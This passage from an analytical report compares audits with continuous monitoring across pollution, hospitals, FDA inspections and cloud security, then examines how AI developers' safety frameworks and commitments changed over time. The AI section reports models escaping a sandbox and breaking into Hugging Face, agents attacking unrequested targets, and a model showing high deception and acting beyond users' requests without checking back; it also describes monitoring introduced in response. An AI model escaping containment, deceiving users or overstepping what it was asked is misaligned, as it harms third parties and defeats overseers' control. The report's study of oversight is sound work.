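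Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut them by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives, not from choosing better auditors. Plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

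The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most because the researchers introduced them together, but it does show that compulsory rotation of auditors was not enough, since Gujarat already had it. The result is a reason for caution about ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, because the client also chooses and pays those auditors. But their rate of false passes could be much lower, because Gujarat's auditors were charging less than an honest audit cost, and many certification bodies answer to an accreditation body that reviews their audits.

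False passes also make decay hard to detect. If the share of plants that break a rule rises from 30% to 40%, but auditors conceal four out of five breaches, the recorded share rises only from 6% to 8%. A regulator could easily mistake that increase for chance variation.

### While inspectors are in the building

Even an honest auditor may see better behaviour than usual, as the slightly lower death rate during unannounced hospital inspections suggests. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared weeks in which the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, was surveying a hospital with the three weeks before and after. According to Healthcare Dive, the study covered 1.7 million Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of those admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared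 with 7.21% in other weeks, a difference of about one death per 550 patients.

The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. The adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74). A change in the kind of patients admitted is unlikely to explain the difference, because patients had no reason to time their admissions around surveys and the number of admissions did not change.

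Healthcare workers evidently could do better than usual, at least for a few days. Healthcare Dive reports that the same vigilance all year at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, but this assumes that staff could sustain the effort of a survey week that long. It is also unclear what staff did differently, since the researchers found no significant change in length of stay or any of their secondary outcomes.

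A surprise visit prevents weeks of preparation, but staff can still be more careful once the surveyors arrive, which limits what the visit can measure.

### Who inspects, and at what time of day

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Audit teams recorded fewer violations if they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or were all male. They also recorded fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the Gujarat result. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that training specific to auditing made a difference to the number of violations recorded, but higher educational qualifications did not.

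These comparisons use ordinary audits, so other explanations are possible. A returning team may find fewer violations because the supplier has corrected those found in the last audit. However, medical-device plants showed a similar pattern, with recalls becoming more likely as the same FDA investigator kept returning. If the plants had only corrected their faults, recalls should not have become more likely. Certification bodies can act on both findings by sending experienced auditors to sites they have not audited before.

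The inspector's schedule also affects the result. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place that had done badly. Inspectors also became more lenient as the day went on. Citations fell by 3.2% with each further inspection in a day, and by 5.1% when a visit might keep the inspector past the end of a shift, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*.

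If an inspector cites 3.2% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, the sixth kitchen would receive about 15% fewer citations than the first, even if all six were equally clean. A kitchen inspected early in the day one year and late in the day the next could therefore appear to have improved when it had not. Inspectors could reduce the harm from missed violations by visiting the riskiest kitchens first. For measuring change over time, a random order would be better because the errors would average out.

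### Announced and unannounced FDA inspections

The FDA has generally inspected American drug plants without notice, while foreign plants could get up to 12 weeks' notice. Mary Denigan-Macauley, a GAO official, told lawmakers that this let foreign companies fix problems before inspectors arrived, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice of inspections. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists visas, translators, access to the site, investigators' safety and the high cost of foreign trips. Notice also ensures that the right records and staff are available. Without it, an investigator could fly to India and find the plant closed for maintenance.

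In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections at drug plants in India and China to find out how advance notice affects the number and type of violations. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*, the agency planned a controlled comparison based on a statistical model. In May 2025 the FDA announced it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign makers of food, essential medicines and other medical products.

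The FDA expanded unannounced foreign inspections before it had the pilot's results. In October 2025 the pilot was about 61% complete and still being evaluated, according to Sweeney. By March 2026 it was only about 62% complete, according to Eglovitch's *FDA official* (2026). The FDA carried out more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*, but that increase doesn't show whether unannounced inspections find more problems.

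To learn whether advance notice affects what inspectors find, the FDA would have to take similar plants and decide at random which ones receive notice. Comparing all announced inspections with all unannounced ones would not answer the question if the agency reserved unannounced inspections for plants it already suspected. The result is hard to predict because twelve weeks' notice gives a factory a long time to tidy up, but comparisons of hospital surveys in Australia and Denmark found no more failures in unannounced surveys than in announced ones.

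Making more inspections unannounced will not help much if there are far fewer of them. If an unannounced inspection has a 60% chance of exposing a fault and an announced one has a 30% chance, halving the number of inspections cancels the gain. Eglovitch reported that the FDA had about 200 investigators for human and animal drugs, and that its focus on riskier plants had kept it from carrying out surveillance inspections every two years. Foreign food inspections fell even as the agency promised more unannounced visits. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that they were at their lowest since 2011, apart from the pandemic, and current and former officials blamed staff cuts.

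### One-day assessments

The FDA also began trying one-day assessments in April 2026, covering food, biological and medical products, and clinical research (FDA, 2026). Richardson and Snow (2026) explain in *One Day at a Time* that the agency uses AI to select lower-risk sites with a strong compliance record, but has not published how the selection works. Investigators don't have to say on arrival that they plan to stay only one day, and they can extend the visit if they find something serious. A full drug inspection covers at least four of a plant's six systems, such as production and laboratory controls, which would be difficult in one day.

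One-day visits could increase the total number of faulty plants the FDA finds, even though each visit is less thorough. Suppose an investigator has ten days to spend on site. Ten one-day visits will find more faulty plants on average than two five-day inspections that each have a 90% chance of detecting a fault, as long as each short visit has more than an 18% chance. This ignores travel time and assumes that faults are equally common at all plants. Short visits also make any given plant more likely to be inspected, which gives its managers more reason to maintain their practices.

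By late April 2026 the FDA had completed about 46 assessments. Most required no action, and it extended some beyond a day. These results do not show whether a short visit detects what a long one would. If 5% of such low-risk sites have a serious fault, inspectors would find two or three in 46 visits if they missed nothing, and about one if they missed half. Chance could easily produce that difference. In May the FDA was still deciding how to judge the pilot, which it planned to continue through fiscal 2026. A better test would borrow the method used in Gujarat and send a full inspection team to a random sample of the same sites soon after the short visits.

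The FDA tried earlier, during the pandemic, to cover more plants at low cost by requesting documents, holding video interviews and watching live tours of factories, but it soon cut back. Redica Systems' *FDA's One-Day Inspections in Context* (2026) counts more than 1,500 of these remote assessments in 2021 but only about 200 a year since 2023. Redica sells inspection data, so it has an interest in the subject, but GAO also reported that the FDA was using remote assessments less. An investigator on site can enter areas that the company would have left out of a video tour.

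### Air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days

Air-quality monitoring in the United States allows a rare comparison of the same places on monitored and unmonitored days. Many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites on all six days of the cycle.

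The air contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had recently been clean. The gap disappeared after a monitor closed, and did not appear at sites that measured every day. Weather cannot explain this pattern, because weather does not follow a six-day cycle that stops when a monitor closes.

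Counties, not individual factories, face penalties for exceeding the limit, so someone had to coordinate the reductions. Local governments probably did some of this. On days when the monitors were running, local governments across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less.

Daily measurement removed the opportunity for this behaviour. In EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and $41,000 if it measured every day. Six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much because much of the expense is in buying and maintaining the equipment. Moving all of the roughly 600 part-time sites to daily measurement would have added about $12 million a year. Secret, randomly chosen dates could have prevented most of the gaming without extra measurements, but the EPA preferred a fixed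 cycle because it was easier to administer.

### Emission monitors in China

Chinese cities used to rely much more on people to report air pollution, which left room for false figures. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* examined their switch to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier on the day each city switched, so officials had probably been underreporting.

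Better data can also improve enforcement. *Informed Enforcement* found that real-time monitors in Chinese cities led local officials to take more action against polluting firms and target them better, which reduced pollution. The monitors helped because officials used the readings and had the power to punish polluters.

Operators can still manipulate automatic monitors. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from monitors in power-station chimneys with satellite data. The chimney monitors recorded a drop in sulphur dioxide after stricter limits took effect in 2014. The satellite data also showed a drop where the new limits were relatively loose, but not in the regions with the tightest limits, where plants had most reason to falsify their readings. Satellites measure a whole column of air and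 cannot isolate one chimney perfectly, so the mismatch is strong grounds for an inspection but doesn't prove fraud at any particular plant.

Valerie Karplus and Mengying Wu later used chimney monitors to study month-long visits by teams of central government inspectors. Sulphur dioxide fell while the inspectors were in a province and rose again after they left, which is closer to a temporary peak in compliance than to decay. Without frequent readings, the inspectors might have believed they had solved the problem.

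A monitoring company can also lose its independence. In China, private firms run the monitoring stations in cities they do not choose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that cities whose leaders could still hope for promotion gave other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors, while cities with leaders aged 58 or over did not. Measured air pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed. Officials may have made real cuts, but the contracts also gave the firm a reason to please them.

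Monitored parties can also avoid bad readings by not taking measurements. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether US air pollution monitors stopped working when local governments expected dirty air. They found that one monitor in Jersey City took about a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Regulators should treat missing data as a possible warning sign, especially if the gaps fall on days when bad readings are likely.

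### Automated checks and FedRAMP

Software companies can monitor many security controls automatically. A program connects to the company's systems, reads their current settings and compares them with a list of rules. For example, it can check every day that nobody on the personnel department's list of leavers still has an active account, whereas a SOC 2 auditor examines only a sample of leavers, months later.

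Detecting faults of this kind faster greatly reduces the time a control is out of order. In the earlier example, a control that breaks every two years on average was out of order about 21% of the time with yearly checks. With daily checks and a week for repairs, that falls to about 1%. Most of the remaining downtime is repair time, so checking every minute would help little.

The US government is trying to build such checks into the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for use by federal agencies. Under FedRAMP's established rules, an independent assessor examines a service before approval and does further tests each year. Between those tests, the provider scans for weaknesses every month, reports those it has not yet repaired, and has 30 days to fix a serious one. FedRAMP calls this continuous monitoring, but a fault that appears just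 after a scan could go unnoticed for a month and unrepaired for another.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the written description of controls with software-generated evidence. The first pilot covered services with less sensitive data. A second, for moderately sensitive data, began in late 2025 and continued into 2026. Its rules called for automated checks of technical settings at least every three days and manual checks at least every three months. FedRAMP planned to open the new route more widely in 2026.

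These changes reduce the delay in finding a fault, but the checking program itself then needs auditing, because a provider could write a check so loosely that it always passes or leave an old server off the list of systems to check. FedRAMP could compare the old and new routes by hiring independent testers to attack a random sample of services from each and count the serious weaknesses.

### What monitors miss

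Continuous monitoring covers only what someone has chosen to measure. Monitoring software can't check a computer that nobody has registered with it, and many of the companies in Verizon's data lacked an adequate inventory of their systems. Staff may also improve what is measured and neglect the rest. If managers track the share of code changes that a second engineer approves, it can reach 100% even if engineers approve changes without reading them.

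A company can falsify a reading at the source. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions during tests, so properly working instruments still gave misleading results. Evidence from compliance software could also be false, as the disputed allegations against Delve illustrate.

Someone also has to respond to the alarms. Target appears not to have responded to several warnings of an intrusion from its security software before thieves stole card data in 2013, according to a report by US Senate committee staff. False alarms make such failures more likely. If a program makes 10,000 checks a day and 0.5% of them raise a false alarm, staff will receive 50 false alarms a day. With one real fault a week, they would have to examine about 350 false alarms for each real one, and would soon have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

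Judgement and culture are harder still to measure. Sensors would not have recorded managers at a drug plant scolding quality staff for reporting bad news, yet this probably affected every other practice there. Proxies such as staff turnover or the number of problems employees report are ambiguous. A drop in reported problems may mean the plant has fewer problems or that employees are afraid to report them. An auditor who interviews staff in private is more likely to find out which.

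### Using the two together

| | Surveillance audit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Skipped steps, poor judgement, unlisted equipment and false records, within the sample | Changes in whatever it measures, on every connected system |
| Delay | Until the next visit, often a year or more | Minutes to days, plus the time staff take to respond |
| Cost | Staff time and travel for each visit; about $3,400 for a US workplace inspection | Equipment, upkeep and people to handle alarms; about $41,000 a year for a daily air monitor in 1993 |
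| Ways to deceive it | Preparing for a known date, choosing a lenient auditor, rewriting records | Tampering with readings, switching the monitor off, moving the problem elsewhere |

Continuous monitoring is harder to cheat than an annual audit because an organisation would have to keep up the deception all year instead of for a week, which would also leave more evidence. But once somebody has found a way to falsify the readings, the deception may continue without further effort until a person inspects the equipment.

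Monitoring data can help auditors decide which sites to visit and when. A regulator with few inspectors could send them to plants whose readings have worsened, stopped, or become suspiciously steady just below the limit. The regulator should keep some visits random, because a company that falsifies its data well would otherwise never be inspected. During a visit, auditors can check what the monitor does not cover, such as whether staff understand the procedure and whether any equipment is missing from the inventory.

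Auditors can also test the monitors with their own instruments, and the checks in Gujarat suggest that they need not repeat every measurement. If an independent team has a 20% chance of rechecking a monitor each quarter, a company that falsifies its readings all year has a 59% chance of facing at least one check. Whether that deters the company depends on the penalty and on whether the company can choose or pay the team.

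## What AI developers have done after setting and meeting thresholds

Outsiders can rarely recheck an AI developer's safeguards the way the independent teams in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings, because most of the safeguards are inside the company. They can read each version of the developer's safety framework, and most of the public evidence concerns the promises made there. A developer can weaken its promises without weakening its safeguards, or the reverse, so a change in one is poor evidence of a change in the other.

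### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 would apply once a model could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models or delaying their release if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

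The company has revised the policy often. The table draws mainly on the version history that Anthropic keeps on its website.

| Version | In force from | Main changes to the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind; tests every three months |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Interval between tests extended to six months |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; threshold for AI research split in two |
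| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Unilateral pause commitment removed; public safety goals and regular risk reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Threshold for AI research clarified; freedom to pause stated explicitly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over external review for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
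| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons revised |

With version 2.0, Anthropic also reported where it had fallen short in the policy's first year. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they could have understated the danger. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests with the required margin for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

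The company said the three extra days had produced better tests, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. That argument is reasonable, but testing less often also means noticing later when a model has crossed a threshold. If a model is equally likely to cross at any time between two rounds of testing, the crossing will go unnoticed for an average of six weeks with tests every three months, and an average of three months with tests every six.

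### The edit before ASL-3

Anthropic reached its compliance milestone for the ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had narrowed that standard in a revision that Anthropic described as minor. The security rules had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A new footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. An employee with unusual skill and legitimate access to company systems could therefore steal the model's weights without Anthropic having failed its own standard.

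The edit was minor if Anthropic's defences that week would have met the older wording anyway, since the result would have been the same. If not, Anthropic reached the milestone partly by lowering the requirement. The company has not published enough about its security for an outsider to tell which is true. In either case, the edit came before the milestone, so it could not itself be decay, and any later decay would have to be measured against the narrower standard.

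Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had been working to improve its safeguards since activating them. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic's claim of continued work is plausible, because new ways of tricking a model keep appearing and a company that did nothing would soon notice more of them succeeding. But this is the company's own account, and it includes no figures for how often the classifiers caught dangerous requests in May 2025 and how often they do now.

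### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and a list of stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

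Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Third, one company alone might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

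Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models. In the two-firm game described earlier, Anthropic was declining to be the firm that maintains safety while its rival cuts it.

The argument has some merit, since the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff. But the reasons don't all support removing the same promise. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, so the third reason applies only to higher levels. The company could have kept the duty to pause when it lacked safeguards it knew it could build, and dropped it only for safeguards it thought impossible. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason for clearer tests, or for acting before it is certain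 that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic had done with ASL-3.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of version 3.0, told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could allow danger to build gradually, without any single moment that raised the alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. A defender of version 3.0 could answer that a threshold gives no warning either if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and that risk reports at least make the company explain itself every few months.

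Anthropic's new public goals are easier to check than its old thresholds, but it describes them as goals, not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two: launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both were one-time tasks, whereas decay affects ongoing work.

Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, which the company said had also been true of version 3.0. Freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty to pause, because it leaves the decision to the people who would bear the commercial cost of pausing.

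### Competitor clauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a competitor clause, which makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

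Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a looser clause, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A footnote in Anthropic's version 2.0 also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

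These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that gives useful help to 1,000 would-be attackers. Before that release, a second developer's strict safeguards would have prevented harm from 1,000 people. Afterwards, the safeguards cost as much as before but prevent harm from perhaps only 50 people, those who would gain help from the second developer's model that they could not already get.

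If every developer reasons this way, one developer's careless release could lead a second to lower its requirements, and the second's release would then weaken the case for restraint at a third. OpenAI's conditions are meant to limit this, but OpenAI judges whether they are met. It also has to assess a rival's safeguards from outside, which is as hard for a competitor as for a customer.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to slow down when it is ahead, rather than letting it loosen its safeguards when a rival is careless. In a close race, however, there may be no company confident that it is ahead, and then the duty to slow down applies to none of them.

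A developer that lowers a safeguard under one of these clauses, and follows the stated conditions, is still complying with its framework, so anyone measuring decay has to count the clause as part of the requirement. Without the public announcement that OpenAI promised, an observer could not tell a permitted adjustment from a lapse.

### How much change the developers announce

Readers can object to a weakened commitment only if they notice the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how easy such changes are to notice. Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its changes, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

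A change counted as material if it affected what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. An account might identify the change, mention it without its direction or substance, or omit it. The strict measure of silence combines the last two groups:

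strict rate = (omitted + partly announced) / all material changes

The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only omitted changes, was 30%. So out of every 100 material changes, developers identified about 36, partly announced 34 and left out 30.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. By the strict measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The people who write the announcements may know only about the changes they intended, which could explain why announcements are incomplete but not why they omit weakenings more often than strengthenings.

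The figure of three-quarters probably overstates the decline. Zhu classed a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. The figure also covers only commitments traced from an earlier version, so new promises elsewhere in the document do not offset the losses. A developer that dropped three vague promises and added a precise, demanding one could have improved its policy and still scored badly.

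An Anthropic Claude model did the first round of coding, although Anthropic is one of the developers in the study. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments. He moved 46 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient rate but could not affect the strict one. Repeat runs of the model agreed well with one another, but the model could have made the same mistake each time, and no second person coded the documents independently.

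How a developer announces a policy change affects whether readers notice it. Anthropic publishes redlines, which are copies of the policy with every alteration marked, but its summaries can understate the changes. It described version 3.1 as two minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity, whereas Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments. All five appeared in the redline, but two counted as silent under the strict measure for someone who read only the summaries. xAI gave no account of its four revisions. In nine cases across the industry, developers replaced a file with altered text under the same web address or version label.

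Zhu excluded the reports that developers publish with each model because those describe what a company did at one time, so his findings cover only promises. They are still indirectly relevant to decay, because an outsider who doesn't know which requirement applied in March cannot tell whether the company had stopped meeting it by September.

### What the scores and grades measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has rated the quality of successive frameworks. When Anthropic moved to version 2.0 of its framework in October 2024, SaferAI lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because the new version was less specific about thresholds and safeguards. A later assessment by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve developers between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria. A low score can reflect a vague document, and the company may still have good safeguards. The earlier and later scores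 also cannot show a trend, because the assessments used different methods.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect their weights. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17% and 11 companies scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged about 54%.

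But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences against theft. The scores also come from a single assessment, so a company that scored poorly may never have adopted the practice, rather than having dropped it. To detect decay, the researchers would have to repeat the assessment with the same rubric and check the results against evidence from inside the companies.

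The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an index in which outside experts grade developers on their safety work. The best grade in both 2025 editions was a C+, and no company received more than that in the Summer 2026 edition. The index therefore shows no obvious sharp decline among the top-graded companies, but it doesn't show that their practices held steady either. Each grade combines many things, including published policies, transparency and plans for future systems, so an improvement in one could offset a decline in another. The experts may also expect more from a company as its models become more dangerous.

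### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI staff tested an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

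That framework committed OpenAI to pause development at this level while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. Fortune described the pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

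OpenAI had therefore slowed down, as it had promised in writing, before it was sure that the condition for doing so applied. The pause came at a commercially awkward time. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic.

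The same article reported online commenters' doubts. People outside the company could not see the evidence that it had finished its security work, and some suspected that "safety" was an excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders could not easily tell which reason was behind the pause. However, OpenAI had named a threshold in advance and announced the possible breach more than a week before it described the pause, which makes an invented excuse less likely.

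OpenAI also changed its safeguards. After the July incident, it introduced a monitoring system meant to flag suspicious activity within 30 minutes, and required it for reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools and its more capable models. By November it was monitoring most internal and external use of its models, including all internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had concluded that sandboxes alone could not contain its most capable models.

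OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Managers may want to reduce this ongoing use once an incident fades from memory, since switching off some of the monitoring would free computing power immediately. If the company published a monthly figure for the share of its training runs under monitoring, outsiders could see whether it was cutting back. A fall in that share while the rule stayed the same would be clear evidence of decay.

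On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026) explained in the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

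OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is the best evidence that a developer's tests can still stop a product under competitive pressure, because persistence is an ability that customers want. But OpenAI announced the decision after The Wall Street Journal had broken the story, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so it had reason to present itself as careful. The decision also shows only that the test stopped a launch once, and the company's safety practices may still weaken later.

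### Calls for a slower pace

By August 2026, the leading developers had adopted the word "pacing" for slowing down without stopping. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research in future, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held that month that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

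In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that in the Hugging Face incident a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

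Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The second would remove the problem Kaplan described in February, because no company would have to slow down alone.

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the proposed slowdown. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives could make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position, so Anthropic has an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

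### Anthropic's threshold and its training delay

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.1 of its policy had defined this as AI doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just researchers' productivity. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In February, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of the threshold for AI research.

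Earlier in November, METR had published its own estimate, based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI's contribution probably explained much of the speedup.

Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

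ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. The company wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making a model act as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He presented both measures as voluntary rather than required by the threshold.

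He called six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. But at the faster pace that METR found, the company can tolerate a longer delay than before. If a generation of models now takes six months instead of twelve, a six-week delay stretches it to about seven and a half, which is still much faster than a year ago. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though other news may have contributed.

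The waiting period is even shorter, at two weeks. If a new frontier model arrives every three months, that is about 15% of the time between models, and staff can continue their research with the previous model while they wait. But the rule should be easy to check, because the wait has a fixed length and a definite starting point. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could compare the date each model finished training with the date researchers first used it. The main uncertainty is which models count as advancing the frontier, which seems to be the company's decision.

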